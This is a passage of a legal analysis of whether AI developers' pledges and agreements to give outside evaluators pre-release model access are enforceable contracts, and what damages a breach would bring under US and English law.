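A promise to the whole world can be a contract. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and said it had put £1,000 in the bank to show it was serious. Louisa Carlill used the ball, caught influenza and won her case in the Court of Appeal in 1892.

The AI pledges lack nearly everything that helped Carlill. They don't ask readers to do anything or offer them anything specific in return. The White House commitments of 2023 are expressly voluntary, and the Seoul signatories promised to consider outside tests only "as appropriate", which is close to the textbook example of an illusory promise.

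The Joint Commitment of September 2026 is a slightly harder case. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, examines the commitment's wording. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers of controls. The negotiator says a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could prove that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The negotiator finds "will" only where the companies agree to keep meeting about standards.

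The signatories of the White House AI accord declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A claimant could call that a promise, but it would be a promise about controls and audits, not about access to models. The companies also got nothing definite in return. There would be a bargain to argue about if the White House had agreed, for example, to hold off regulation for two years, but the text contains no such term. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, the document carries no legal weight. Trump's phrase "morally binding" would help the companies in court, because people tend to say that about promises they don't expect a judge to enforce.

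### The British memoranda

The British government has published memoranda of understanding with three leading developers, and all three disclaim legal effect. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic and AISI will continue their research collaboration. The memorandum's closing clause describes it as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has the same clause and a weaker section on AISI, in which cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore" various subjects. Neither memorandum contains a promise of access to a model before release.

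Google went further five months later. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company promises AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". But "priority" need not mean "before release", so Google could arguably comply by giving AISI generous usage limits on a model that customers already have. The memorandum is also "voluntary, not legally binding", so an English court following *Rose and Frank* would almost certainly refuse to enforce it.

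These disclaimers cover only the documents that contain them. All three memoranda leave other binding agreements unaffected, and such agreements may well exist. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces a separate research memorandum with Google that builds on existing testing. Kelly quotes AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, telling Parliament that it has "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers". Developers are unlikely to hand over unreleased models without enforceable confidentiality rules, so some of those arrangements are probably contracts. The public record doesn't show whether any of them obliges a developer to hand over its next model.

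### Are the CAISI agreements contracts?

The American position is less clear because the government has published none of the agreements' text. NIST called the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding (MOUs). After the renegotiation, a spokesperson said that they "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), so they are still memoranda. For Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST's announcement refers only to "agreements".

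The type of agreement matters because NIST has a more formal option, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Congress created CRADAs for joint work between federal laboratories and outside parties (15 U.S.C. § 3710a). The laboratory contributes staff, facilities, equipment or know-how but may not pay the company, and the company contributes its own resources or money towards specified research. The laboratory can also withhold the results from freedom-of-information requesters for up to five years, which would appeal to a developer.

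A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is much easier to enforce than an ordinary memorandum, since each side contributes something in exchange for what the other provides. In *Spectrum Sciences v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims held that the Air Force had breached a CRADA by disclosing a company's proprietary information. NIST required companies that joined its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large research group, to sign a CRADA.

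If Google's 2026 agreement is a CRADA that includes a promise of access, the government might be able to enforce it. The evidence leans slightly against that reading, because NIST presented the new agreements as building on the older ones, which are memoranda, and stressed how flexible the drafting was.

An agreement's title alone doesn't decide whether it is binding. In *Total Medical Management v. United States* (1997), a federal appeals court held that any agreement with the government can be a contract if both sides meant to make one, each gave something, and the official who signed had authority. In *Texaco v. Pennzoil* (1987), a dispute between private companies, a Texas court upheld a jury's finding that Getty Oil's owners had committed themselves to Pennzoil through a "memorandum of agreement" while the lawyers were still drafting the final contract. Texaco, which had bought Getty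 in the meantime, faced billions of dollars in damages.

Even so, a court would struggle with a term as loose as "major new models" and the lack of a minimum testing time, much as the Illinois court did in *Cheever*. The agreements may be more precise than the announcement, but Haven (2024) noted in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that the announcement mentioned no enforcement mechanism and no consequence for ignoring evaluation results.

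The confidential framework under the June 2026 executive order looks even less like a contract. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither side has to reveal whether a company took part. Officials would not let the companies copy the document, and businesses seldom accept legal duties without a copy of the terms.

### A developer's own policy

Developers also describe outside testing in their safety frameworks and on their websites. The English case *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989) closely fits such statements. A bank lent money to a subsidiary after the parent company refused to guarantee the loan and wrote instead that it was "our policy" to ensure that the subsidiary could pay its debts. The subsidiary failed when the tin market collapsed, and the parent refused to pay. The Court of Appeal ruled for the parent because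 it had truthfully described its policy at the time and had not promised to keep it. A developer that writes "our policy is to give external testers early access" could make the same argument.

American judges have reached similar results with privacy policies. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines* (2004), passengers sued because the airline had given their data to NASA despite the privacy policy on its website. A federal judge in North Dakota dismissed the contract claim, holding that broad statements of company policy don't generally create contracts. The passengers also hadn't alleged that they read the policy, which weakened their claim.

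Courts are more likely to enforce a company's policy when the company uses it to get something in return. Several state courts have enforced employee handbooks on the theory that staff kept working in return, starting with cases such as *Pine River State Bank v. Mettille* (1983) in Minnesota. A developer that used its access policy to persuade an evaluator to sign up might therefore be bound by it. But the developer could usually avoid liability by changing the policy before departing from it. California's Supreme Court held in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that an employer could end an open-ended job security policy after reasonable notice, and in most safety frameworks developers explicitly reserve the right to revise them.

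### The signed agreement

The agreement in the running example has a much stronger case for being a binding contract. Two organisations signed a detailed document about work that both cared about, and neither disclaimed legal effect. The evaluator isn't paid, but it gives something in return if it promises to run the tests, share its findings or keep the model secret. Under the chocolate wrappers case, a court would not ask whether that was worth as much as the access. The twenty-one-day period is also specific enough for anyone to check.

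The developer might still argue that "near-final" is too vague, but it gave the evaluator 2 days with some version and evidently knew which one was meant. It might also point to a cancellation clause, but a right to cancel on notice would not excuse it if it never gave notice. A right to shorten the testing "at its sole discretion" could defeat the evaluator's claim altogether.

| Form of promise | Did the developer mean to bind itself? | Did it get something in return? | Are the terms definite? | Can it change its mind? | Likely result |
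|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | No | Nothing specific | Rarely | Yes | No contract |
| Published UK memorandum | No, by express clause | Mutual cooperation | Not on access before release | Yes | No contract |
| CAISI agreement | Probably not if a memorandum, probably yes if a CRADA | Feedback and research | Unclear; text unpublished | Unclear | Doubtful |
| Developer's own policy | Rarely | Usually nothing | Sometimes | Usually, by revising it | Rarely a contract |
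| Signed agreement with a private evaluator | Yes, unless it disclaims this | Testing, findings, confidentiality | Yes, if it sets days and a version | Depends on the cancellation clause | Contract |

### What if the evaluator gave nothing in return?

If a developer promises pre-release testing by an outside evaluator in an email, and the evaluator promises nothing in return, there is probably no consideration and so no ordinary contract. American courts may still enforce the promise under promissory estoppel if someone reasonably relied on it. Section 90 of the Restatement of Contracts sets out the requirements.

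A binding contract requires a promise, such as "You will have 21 days with a near-final version." "We hope to get you in early" isn't one.

The developer should reasonably have expected the evaluator to act on the promise, because nobody can test a frontier model for 21 days without preparing, and developers know this from their own testing teams.

The evaluator must have acted because of the promise. It spent $150,000, but the developer will reply that such an organisation would have built many of the tests anyway. That reply has some force for the $90,000 of reusable work. The other $60,000 went on tests that only made sense for this model, so the promise almost certainly caused that spending.

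Lastly, enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. The developer will probably point to the unchanged release and argue that there was no injustice if the model was safe. But the evaluator is complaining about its wasted money, which is gone whether the model turned out safe or dangerous. A judge could still consider the good test results, since "injustice" is a vague word, but they shouldn't matter much. Section 90 also lets the court limit the remedy, so an evaluator that proves injustice still can't be sure how much it will recover.

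American courts have applied promissory estoppel to people in roughly the evaluator's position. In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a grocery chain repeatedly assured a baker named Hoffman that $18,000 would get him a franchise. Hoffman sold his bakery and made other costly preparations before the chain raised its price. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let him recover what he lost by relying on the chain's assurances, although the two sides had never agreed on a contract.

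*Cohen v. Cowles Media* is even more useful because it involved a promise that was binding only morally. Two Minnesota newspapers promised to keep a political source, Dan Cohen, anonymous but named him anyway, and he lost his job. The state's supreme court held in 1990 that reporters and sources don't usually think they are making a contract, and that a moral commitment isn't enough for one. After the US Supreme Court rejected the newspapers' free speech defence, the Minnesota court upheld a $200,000 award in 1992 under promissory estoppel. So a developer can't assume that calling its promise voluntary protects it from a claim by an evaluator that spent money because of the promise. An explicit warning not to rely on the promise offers more protection, because it makes reasonable reliance hard to show.

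An English evaluator would be much worse off. In *Combe v Combe* (1951), the Court of Appeal held that promissory estoppel can stop someone from going back on a promise not to enforce existing rights, but can't create a new right to sue. The court applied that limit in *Baird Textile Holdings v Marks & Spencer* (2001). Baird had supplied the retailer with clothes for about 30 years when the retailer ended the arrangement without reasonable notice. The court found no contract to keep buying, partly because the terms were too uncertain, and it didn't let Baird rely on estoppel instead. AISI would face the same difficulty if it argued that years of early access to Anthropic's models entitled it to Mythos 5.1.

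### Who may sue

The evaluator can sue on its own agreement, but it may not want to. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess, and suing would put future access at risk. A suit could also lose money, because American litigants normally pay their own legal costs and a contested case could easily cost more than the $60,000 at stake. The threat of a suit might still help an evaluator negotiate over the next model.

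A government can sue for breach of contract only if it signed a binding agreement. The US government could enforce a CRADA, though the decision to sue would be partly political, especially now that staff at the testing centre report informally to a White House office. The British government could not enforce its published memoranda. In the running example neither government is a party, so neither has a contract claim.

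Users and the general public would have to sue as third-party beneficiaries, outsiders who may enforce a contract because the parties meant it to benefit them. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that an outsider who would gain from a contract must also show that benefiting them was a motivating purpose of it and that letting them sue fits the parties' goals and reasonable expectations. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets outsiders sue if the contract expressly allows it or a term purports to benefit them. The contract must identify them by name, class or description, and the parties can exclude the right, as commercial lawyers routinely do.

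Promises to governments are no easier for the public to enforce. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), businesses had taken federal money to train and employ disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles and allegedly failed to do so. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not sue, even though the programme existed to help them.

*Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009) is the obvious comparison for a broken corporate promise. Workers at factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua made goods for Wal-Mart, whose supply contracts included a code of conduct on pay, hours and working conditions. The code provided for factory inspections and allowed Wal-Mart to cancel orders from suppliers that broke it. The workers claimed that Wal-Mart had failed to inspect properly and that they could enforce the code as its beneficiaries. The federal appeals court for the Ninth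 Circuit, which covers California, upheld the dismissal of their case. It read the code as allowing Wal-Mart to inspect the factories but not requiring it to.

The workers also argued that they were beneficiaries of the suppliers' promises to treat them decently. The court answered that Wal-Mart had received those promises, not made them, so it could not owe the workers anything under them.

*Doe* partly supports critics of AI pledges who say outsiders can't enforce corporate codes. Judges won't turn a company's public standards into duties to the people those standards protect unless the wording supports it. Otherwise, the case is only loosely comparable to a developer's testing promise. The developer is more like the factory than like Wal-Mart, because it lets an inspector in, and the evaluator is more like Wal-Mart. *Doe* would therefore be most useful to an evaluator sued by a user for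 not testing a model it had a right to test. A user suing a developer is more like a worker suing the factory, and the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide that case.

Users would probably still lose. The workers in *Doe* were at least a definite group described in the code, while an AI model may have hundreds of millions of users, and no developer would knowingly let all of them sue over a testing schedule. Users would also have trouble showing any loss if the release would have been the same with testing. *Doe* has no bearing on the evaluator's claim, since the developer made its promise directly to the evaluator.

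### Should the pledges stay non-binding?

Some people think it's good that courts can't enforce most of these promises, because companies will promise more when they can't be sued. If lawyers had expected litigation over the Seoul commitments, they would probably have cut them down further or advised against signing. Testing methods also change every few months, so a contract based on last year's tests could oblige a developer to spend its evaluators' time on outdated ones. The Australian government gives a similar reason for its "high-level, non-legally-binding arrangements" with AI companies, which it uses to set expectations and build relationships. Informal deals have also led to testing, including more than 40 evaluations by CAISI by May 2026.

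The conflict over Mythos 5.1 seems to strengthen this case. If a contract had required Anthropic to give AISI early access and the White House had asked the company to wait, Anthropic would have had to break the contract or refuse the White House's request.

Critics answer that an unenforceable promise may be worth little. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, accepted that the White House commitments were voluntary but argued that their legitimacy depended on some other way to enforce them. They wanted companies and civil society groups to set deadlines, commission independent audits and agree on consequences for failure. They warned that without these measures the commitments could become a "self-governance thought experiment".

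The claim that companies promise more when they can't be sued is also weaker than it sounds, because the pledges are so vague. Companies were already careful, using phrases such as "as appropriate" and "if at all". Protection from lawsuits may have brought in more signatures, but it produced no public commitment to a set number of days for testing.

The parties to a contract can also agree to update the tests, postpone access on notice or excuse a developer whose government intervenes. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court excused an aircraft maker for late deliveries after officials had informally pressed it to put Vietnam War orders first. The contract excused delays caused by government acts, and the court did not require a formal order. A similar clause could have protected Anthropic in September 2026 while still requiring it to give AISI the model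 once Washington had finished.

The case for keeping testing promises informal is strongest for broad summit pledges, where the realistic alternative to a vague promise may be no promise. It is much weaker when a developer asks a non-profit to spend $150,000 preparing for a particular model. The evaluator has to rely on the developer's promise because it must hire people before the model arrives.

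## What damages are owed if the model would have been released anyway?

Suppose the agreement in the running example is a contract and nobody disputes the breach. The developer gave 2 days of access instead of 21, and it will probably say that it owes nothing because the other 19 days would have made no difference to the release. Courts don't accept that as a complete defense. The evaluator can probably recover the $60,000 it wasted on preparation, whatever the tests would have found. But if the model would have been released anyway, larger damages are very hard to win, and claims by people whom the model harms later usually fail.

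### What the evaluator lost

The basic rule for contract damages, from the English case *Robinson v Harman* (1848), is that money should put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. American courts follow the same rule and call the result expectation damages. With 21 days of access, the unpaid evaluator would have had test results and a report it could publish. It now has no report, but it lost no fee, so its financial loss is about zero.

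A paid evaluator could recover more. If the developer had promised $200,000 for the completed tests and then refused to pay, the evaluator could claim that sum, less whatever it saved by stopping after 2 days. An unpaid evaluator might argue that a prominent report would have brought in donations. Courts award damages for such losses only if the developer could have foreseen them when it made the contract and the evaluator can prove them with reasonable certainty. A foundation's written offer of a grant for the report might be enough, but a general hope of attracting donors wouldn't be.

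The evaluator's better option is to claim its wasted spending. In *Anglia Television v Reed* (1972), the American actor Robert Reed pulled out of a television film shortly before shooting, and the project collapsed. Anglia couldn't say what profit the film would have made, so the English Court of Appeal let it recover the £2,750 it had spent. Section 349 of the Restatement gives American claimants a similar choice. This evaluator could claim the $60,000 it spent on work it can't reuse.

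The developer can fairly object that damages shouldn't leave anyone better off than performance would have, and this evaluator would have spent the money and earned nothing back even if the developer had kept its promise. In *C & P Haulage v Middleton* (1983), a man had improved business premises that he occupied under a short licence, and the owner threw him out early. The Court of Appeal awarded him only £10, because under the contract he would have lost the improvements anyway when the licence ended.

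Still, the evaluator should win this argument. Middleton had no right to keep his improvements, but the evaluator had a right to the knowledge about the model and the report that its money was meant to produce. In *Security Stove v. American Railway Express* (1932), a carrier delivered part of a Missouri company's new furnace too late for a trade show. The company had gone to exhibit the furnace, not to sell it there, but the court still awarded the cost of the wasted trip. An English judge reasoned similarly in 2017, when a hospital trust sued the supplier ATOS over a failed electronic records system. The system was never going to make money, so the judge presumed that its benefits would have been worth at least what the trust had spent.

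The burden of proof also favours the evaluator. In *L. Albert & Son v. Armstrong Rubber* (1949), a federal appeals court let a buyer claim the cost of foundations it had built for machines that arrived late, unless the seller could prove that the buyer would have lost the money anyway. The developer would have to show that the report was worth less than $60,000 to the evaluator, which had willingly spent $150,000 preparing to write it.

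The developer may also argue that the evaluator should have run its tests on the public model, since an injured party can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided. Whether that would have reduced the loss depends on what the evaluator built, because tests for a version without safeguards may be useless on a product that refuses the questions. In the running example, the $60,000 is the loss that remains after the evaluator has saved everything it can.

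If a judge rejected even the $60,000, the evaluator would get nominal damages, a token sum for a breach that caused no provable loss, usually a dollar in America and a pound or two in England.

### What would the developer have paid for a waiver?

The evaluator could also ask for the amount a developer would reasonably have paid in advance to be free of its promise. If each day of earlier release is worth $1 million to the developer, the 19 missing days are worth $19 million. If a fair price is 5% of that value, it comes to $950,000, nearly 16 times the cost of the wasted preparation.

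The 5% comes from an English property case, *Wrotham Park v Parkside Homes* (1974). A builder put up houses on land where a covenant restricted building. The neighbouring estate that held the covenant lost no value, and the judge refused to order the builder to demolish homes that people needed. He thought a token sum would be plainly unjust, so he awarded 5% of the builder's expected profit as a reasonable price for relaxing the covenant, even though the estate would never have agreed to sell. That helps a non-profit evaluator, which would probably refuse to sell a waiver because selling one would ruin its reputation for independence.

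The $950,000 figure makes sense only if the developer had to choose between breaking its promise and releasing the model 19 days later. If it could have handed over a near-final version three weeks before the planned date, skipping the tests saved it no time. It would then have paid much less for a waiver, perhaps enough to cover some engineers' time and the risk of an embarrassing report. The developer could argue that no near-final version existed until two days before launch, but that would admit that keeping the promise would have delayed the release. If it instead argues that the release date would have been the same, it has no good excuse for withholding the model.

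English courts have become stricter about when a claimant can get this kind of award, which they now call negotiating damages. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Morris-Garner v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018). The founder of a business that supported young people leaving care had sold her share for £3.15 million and promised not to compete for three years. She and a colleague had already set up a rival company, which began trading within months, and they later sold it for £12.8 million. The trial judge would have let the old business claim the price of releasing them from their promises.

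The UK Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back for the judge to measure the business's actual losses. It noted that the old business's accountants had put its lost profits at between £3.4 million and £4.6 million, so the loss was an ordinary kind, even if it was difficult to calculate. The price of a release from the promise is the right measure only when the breach deprives the claimant of a valuable asset that the broken right created or protected. The court gave covenants over land and intellectual property agreements as examples.

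The evaluator would probably fail that test. It could argue that early access is scarce and valuable, that the developer paid nothing to avoid providing it, and that the right to publish resembles the rights a publisher buys. But the evaluator couldn't have sold its access to anyone else, and the promise didn't protect the evaluator's land, patents or secrets. A judge would more likely treat it as a promise to cooperate.

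An English court that could have granted an injunction when the case began may award damages instead, and may base them on the price of a waiver. An evaluator that sued before the release but failed to get an order might therefore still claim something like the $950,000. If it sued after the release, it would probably lose this claim, because a court could no longer order pre-release access. American judges often use hypothetical licence fees in patent cases but seldom for ordinary broken promises.

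### Can a court take the developer's profits?

In rare cases a court makes the person who broke a contract hand over what they gained. The House of Lords accepted this for the first time in *Attorney General v. Blake and Another* (2000). George Blake was a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union. When he joined the service he had promised in writing not to disclose official information without permission, but in 1990 he published an autobiography without asking for clearance. Its contents were no longer secret, so the government couldn't show any financial loss, but the Lords awarded it a sum equal to the roughly £90,000 that the publisher still owed him.

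An evaluator could cite Blake's case because he, too, skipped a review that might have found nothing harmful. But Lord Nicholls, who gave the main speech, said courts should take profits only in exceptional cases. He suggested asking whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in preventing the profitable activity itself. The government had one, because intelligence services depend on their officers and informers trusting that nobody will sell their story. An evaluator has an interest in examining a model, which isn't the same as an interest in stopping its sale. Lord Nicholls also agreed that a cynical and deliberate breach on its own doesn't justify taking profits.

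He also discussed "skimped" performance, which fairly describes giving the evaluator 2 days instead of 21. When someone pays for a full service and gets a cheaper one, ordinary damages should refund the difference. The evaluator paid nothing, so it has no refund to claim.

A government with a binding agreement would have a better case than a private evaluator. Checking whether models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks serves a public interest close to the kind the Lords protected in *Blake*. However, the published British memoranda aren't binding, and it is doubtful whether the American ones are.

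American law may be a little more generous to claimants. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had broken his promise to get the agency's clearance before publishing a book about Vietnam. Nothing in the book was classified, but the US Supreme Court still took his profits, calling nominal damages a hollow alternative. Three justices dissented, partly because the agency would have had to clear the book if he had submitted it. This is the strongest precedent for a claimant against the argument that a skipped review would have changed nothing. It is weaker here because Snepp held a position of special trust, while a developer and its evaluator are independent organisations that bargained with each other.

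In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the US Supreme Court ordered Nebraska to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's losses and another $1.8 million from Nebraska's gains, after Nebraska knowingly risked taking more river water than a settlement allowed. But the dispute was between two states over an agreement with the force of federal law, and the water was worth more to Nebraska's farmers than to those in Kansas. An American judge would have to extend the case well beyond its facts to cover a testing promise.

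Whether the model would have been released anyway also affects how much profit a court can take from the developer. If the breach brought the release forward by 19 days, the developer gained up to $19 million, but if the model would have come out at the same time anyway, it gained only what it saved by not supporting the tests. The evaluator could cite *Snepp* to argue for more, since the court there took the proceeds of the whole book, but few judges would take a model's entire revenue because an evaluator lost 19 days of access to it.

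### Skipped procedures that would have changed nothing

Courts have often dealt with the developer's main excuse, that the result would have been the same anyway, in disputes about schools, prisons and jobs. *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), a US Supreme Court case, involved two Chicago pupils suspended for 20 days without a proper hearing. Jarius Piphus was suspended because a principal believed he had been smoking marijuana, and Silas Brisco because he refused to take off an earring that his school associated with gangs. The appeals court held that both were owed substantial damages even if a fair hearing would have led to the same suspensions.

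The Supreme Court reversed that decision. If the suspensions were justified, the pupils couldn't recover anything for the missed lessons. They could still recover for distress caused by the lack of a hearing, but only if they proved it. Otherwise each would get nominal damages of no more than one dollar. The court allowed nominal damages because the right to a hearing doesn't depend on whether the pupil would have won.

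In *Carey* the justices reasoned that damages should match the interest a right protects. The right to a hearing mainly protects people from mistaken punishment, and a justified suspension isn't a mistake. If the purpose of a testing promise is only to keep dangerous models off the market, releasing a safe model without testing does little harm. But the agreement in the running example gave the evaluator access and a right to publish, but no power over the release. Its main purpose was to let the evaluator learn about the model and tell people what it found. The developer completely defeated that purpose, even if the model was safe.

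The UK Supreme Court was more divided about the same problem in *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011). The Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners who were awaiting deportation, but between 2006 and 2008 officials secretly applied a near-total ban on releasing them. They held Walumba Lumba and Kadian Mighty under the secret policy, although they could and would have lawfully detained both men without it. Six of the nine justices found the government liable for false imprisonment, because a person can sue for that wrong without showing any harm. The other three thought the claim failed because the men would have been detained anyway. A different majority of six set the damages at £1. Lord Hope, Lord Walker and Lady Hale would have awarded more, to mark how serious the violation was.

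As with false imprisonment, a claimant can win a breach of contract case without proving harm. The developer is therefore still liable if testing wouldn't have changed the release, but the damages may be only nominal. The evaluator also couldn't expect extra damages to mark the importance of the promise, since most of the justices refused them even to men whom the state had unlawfully imprisoned.

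English employment tribunals have the most experience of estimating what a missing procedure would have changed. Their method comes from *Polkey v A. E. Dayton Services Ltd* (1987). Polkey's employer made him redundant without warning. The tribunal thought his treatment heartless but rejected his claim because consulting him wouldn't have changed the result. The House of Lords rejected this approach, holding that a tribunal must judge what the employer did, "not what he might have done", and that what would have happened otherwise affects only the compensation.

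The Lords quoted an earlier judge's example of an employer that sacks its accountant for theft without any real grounds. The dismissal is unfair even if evidence of embezzlement turns up later, but that evidence reduces the compensation. Similarly, the clean results that other testers reported after the release can reduce what the developer owes, but the developer still broke its promise by giving 2 days of access instead of 21.

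Tribunals now reduce compensation by the chance that a fair process would have led to dismissal anyway, which lawyers call the Polkey deduction. A worker who lost £10,000 in wages and had a 70% chance of losing the job anyway would get £3,000. The deduction can reach 100%, but the employer has to justify it. In *Grayson v Paycare* (2016), a company had made its whole external sales team redundant without consulting anyone, and the lower tribunal cut the head of sales' award to nothing. The Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned that because no evidence showed that a fair process was certain to have led to dismissal.

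He also explained that a tribunal must assume the employer would have consulted in good faith and with an open mind, because consultation with a closed mind is always useless. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to argue that testing was pointless because it would have ignored the results. But this rule belongs to employment law, where a statute requires employers to act reasonably. A contract judge might well note that the agreement left the release decision to the developer.

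A Polkey deduction would also leave the $60,000 unchanged. It reduces losses that depend on the final decision, such as a dismissed worker's wages. The evaluator lost its preparation money when the developer failed to provide access, and would have lost the same amount even if the model had later turned out to be dangerous.

### Would the release really have been the same?

So far we have assumed that the model would have been released unchanged, but in a real case the developer would have to persuade a judge of that, usually without the best evidence. Nobody can know what the evaluator would have found in the 19 days, because its tests never ran. Other testers examined the model after release and found nothing that would have delayed it, which is good evidence for the developer. But they may have tested a later version with its safeguards on, and they didn't have the tests that the evaluator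 had built.

Testing can also change a model without delaying it. Anthropic strengthened its defences after government testers found ways around them. A published report might have led some customers to choose a different model. So even if the developer proves that the release date would have been the same, it might not prove that the model and customers' choices would have been.

Judges have long been suspicious of wrongdoers who benefit from missing evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith wouldn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

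The modern American version of this idea comes from *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures*, a 1946 US Supreme Court case in which Chicago cinema owners accused film distributors of conspiring to keep new films from them. Nobody could say exactly what the cinema would have earned without the conspiracy. The court held that the wrongdoer must bear the risk of uncertainty that its own wrong created, so the jury could make a reasonable estimate but couldn't simply guess.

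This principle helps the evaluator prove only the amount of its loss. In *Story Parchment Co. v. Paterson Parchment Paper Co* (1931), the US Supreme Court had already limited it to losses that certainly resulted from the wrong and are "only uncertain in respect of their amount". An evaluator that proves it lost a grant can therefore get help with estimating the size of the grant, but it can't use the developer's secrecy to make up for a lack of proof that it lost any money.

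The burden of proof therefore depends on the claim. The evaluator must prove that the breach caused it a loss. If it does, and the developer says the loss would have happened anyway, the developer should have to prove that. In *Carey* the schools had to show that the suspensions were justified, and in *Grayson* the company had to satisfy the tribunal. A developer that kept its own test logs would be in a much better position than one relying only on its own testimony.

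### What is a 5% chance of delay worth?

Suppose the evidence suggests a 5% chance that the full tests would have found a problem serious enough to delay the release by ten days. Civil courts normally ask whether something is more likely than not. On that approach, a 5% chance counts as zero, and so does a 45% chance.

English contract law makes an exception for people who were promised a chance. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an actress entered a beauty contest run by the theatre manager Seymour Hicks. e-lawresources' *Chaplin v Hicks* recounts that she was one of 50 finalists competing for 12 acting jobs, but her invitation to the interview arrived too late. A jury awarded her £100. Hicks argued that nobody could calculate the value of such a chance, but the Court of Appeal rejected the argument, even though the result depended on what someone else would have decided. The finalists had on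 average a 24% chance of a job, so under the usual rule she would have got nothing.

The evaluator could argue that it also lost a chance to discover something important. But the 5% has to be a percentage of a sum of money. A ten-day delay would have cost the developer $10 million, so avoiding a 5% chance of that delay was worth $500,000 to the developer. Contract damages measure the evaluator's loss, though, and the evaluator would have earned nothing from the delay.

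Suppose a foundation had also promised the evaluator $400,000 if its tests led a developer to fix a serious problem before release. A 5% chance of that grant is worth $20,000. The evaluator couldn't recover this as well as the $60,000 it wasted on preparation, because it would have had to spend that money to win the grant. It would do better to claim the $60,000.

The developer would also argue that the clean tests after release might shrink the 5% to almost nothing, because a court can consider events after the breach when it calculates damages. In *The Golden Victory* (2007), a shipping company broke a long charter, and war in Iraq later gave it a right to cancel. The House of Lords held that it owed nothing for the period after the war began. The developer would add that it never promised to act on the findings, whereas the judges in *Chaplin* had to choose 12 winners. Courts are usually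 reluctant to award damages on the assumption that a defendant would have done more than its contract required.

| Measure | Amount in the running example | Does the unchanged release reduce it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation damages | About $0, as the evaluator was unpaid | No | Nothing to award |
| Wasted preparation | $60,000 | No | Probably available |
| Nominal damages | $1 | No | Available if no loss is proved |
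| Price of a waiver | $950,000 if the breach avoided a 19-day delay | Yes, by a lot | Unlikely after *Morris-Garner* |
| Developer's profits | Up to $19 million on the same assumption | Yes, almost to nothing | Very unlikely outside cases like *Blake* |
| Lost chance of a $400,000 grant | $20,000 at a 5% chance | Yes, if later tests show the chance was smaller | Possible, but worth less than the wasted preparation |

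### People harmed by the model later

Someone who never dealt with the developer or the evaluator might suffer a much greater loss. Suppose that six months after the release a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, and patients are hurt. The patients can't sue on the evaluator's contract, but they can sue the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their injuries by that failure.

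The broken promise would help claimants argue that the company did not take reasonable care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force in the United States because judges and juries can use them to decide what a reasonable company would do. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes how this could happen as companies make similar commitments, experts come to agree that the practice is sensible, and it becomes common enough for a claimant to call it the industry's best practice. Wildeford also warns that companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments whenever they like, which would weaken the argument.

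A company can be negligent even if it does what everyone else does. Kierans and colleagues cite *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs then carried working radios, but the judges still found the tug owners at fault, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. A judge could similarly ask whether 21 days of outside testing was a small burden compared with the danger. The cargo owners also proved that working radios would have prevented the loss, because the tugs' captains would have heard the weather reports and taken shelter. The patients would find it much harder to prove that testing would have prevented their harm.

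American law also recognises a claim for a failed undertaking. Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who takes on a task for someone else that is necessary to protect others can be liable for physical harm if they do it carelessly. This applies only if the carelessness increased the risk, the harm happened because someone relied on the task, or the person had taken over a duty that another owed to the victims. The patients might say that the hospital bought the model because the developer had promised outside testing. The developer would answer that it only agreed to let an evaluator in and never promised to protect hospitals.

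Either way, the patients would have to show that testing would have prevented the attack. That depends on several steps, and their chances multiply. Suppose the evaluator had a 60% chance of finding the weakness in 19 more days and, if it did, the developer had an 80% chance of fixing it before release. The chance that testing would have prevented the harm is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, so the patients would narrowly lose even though each step was more likely than not. The criminal might also have used another company's model, which would lower the figure further.

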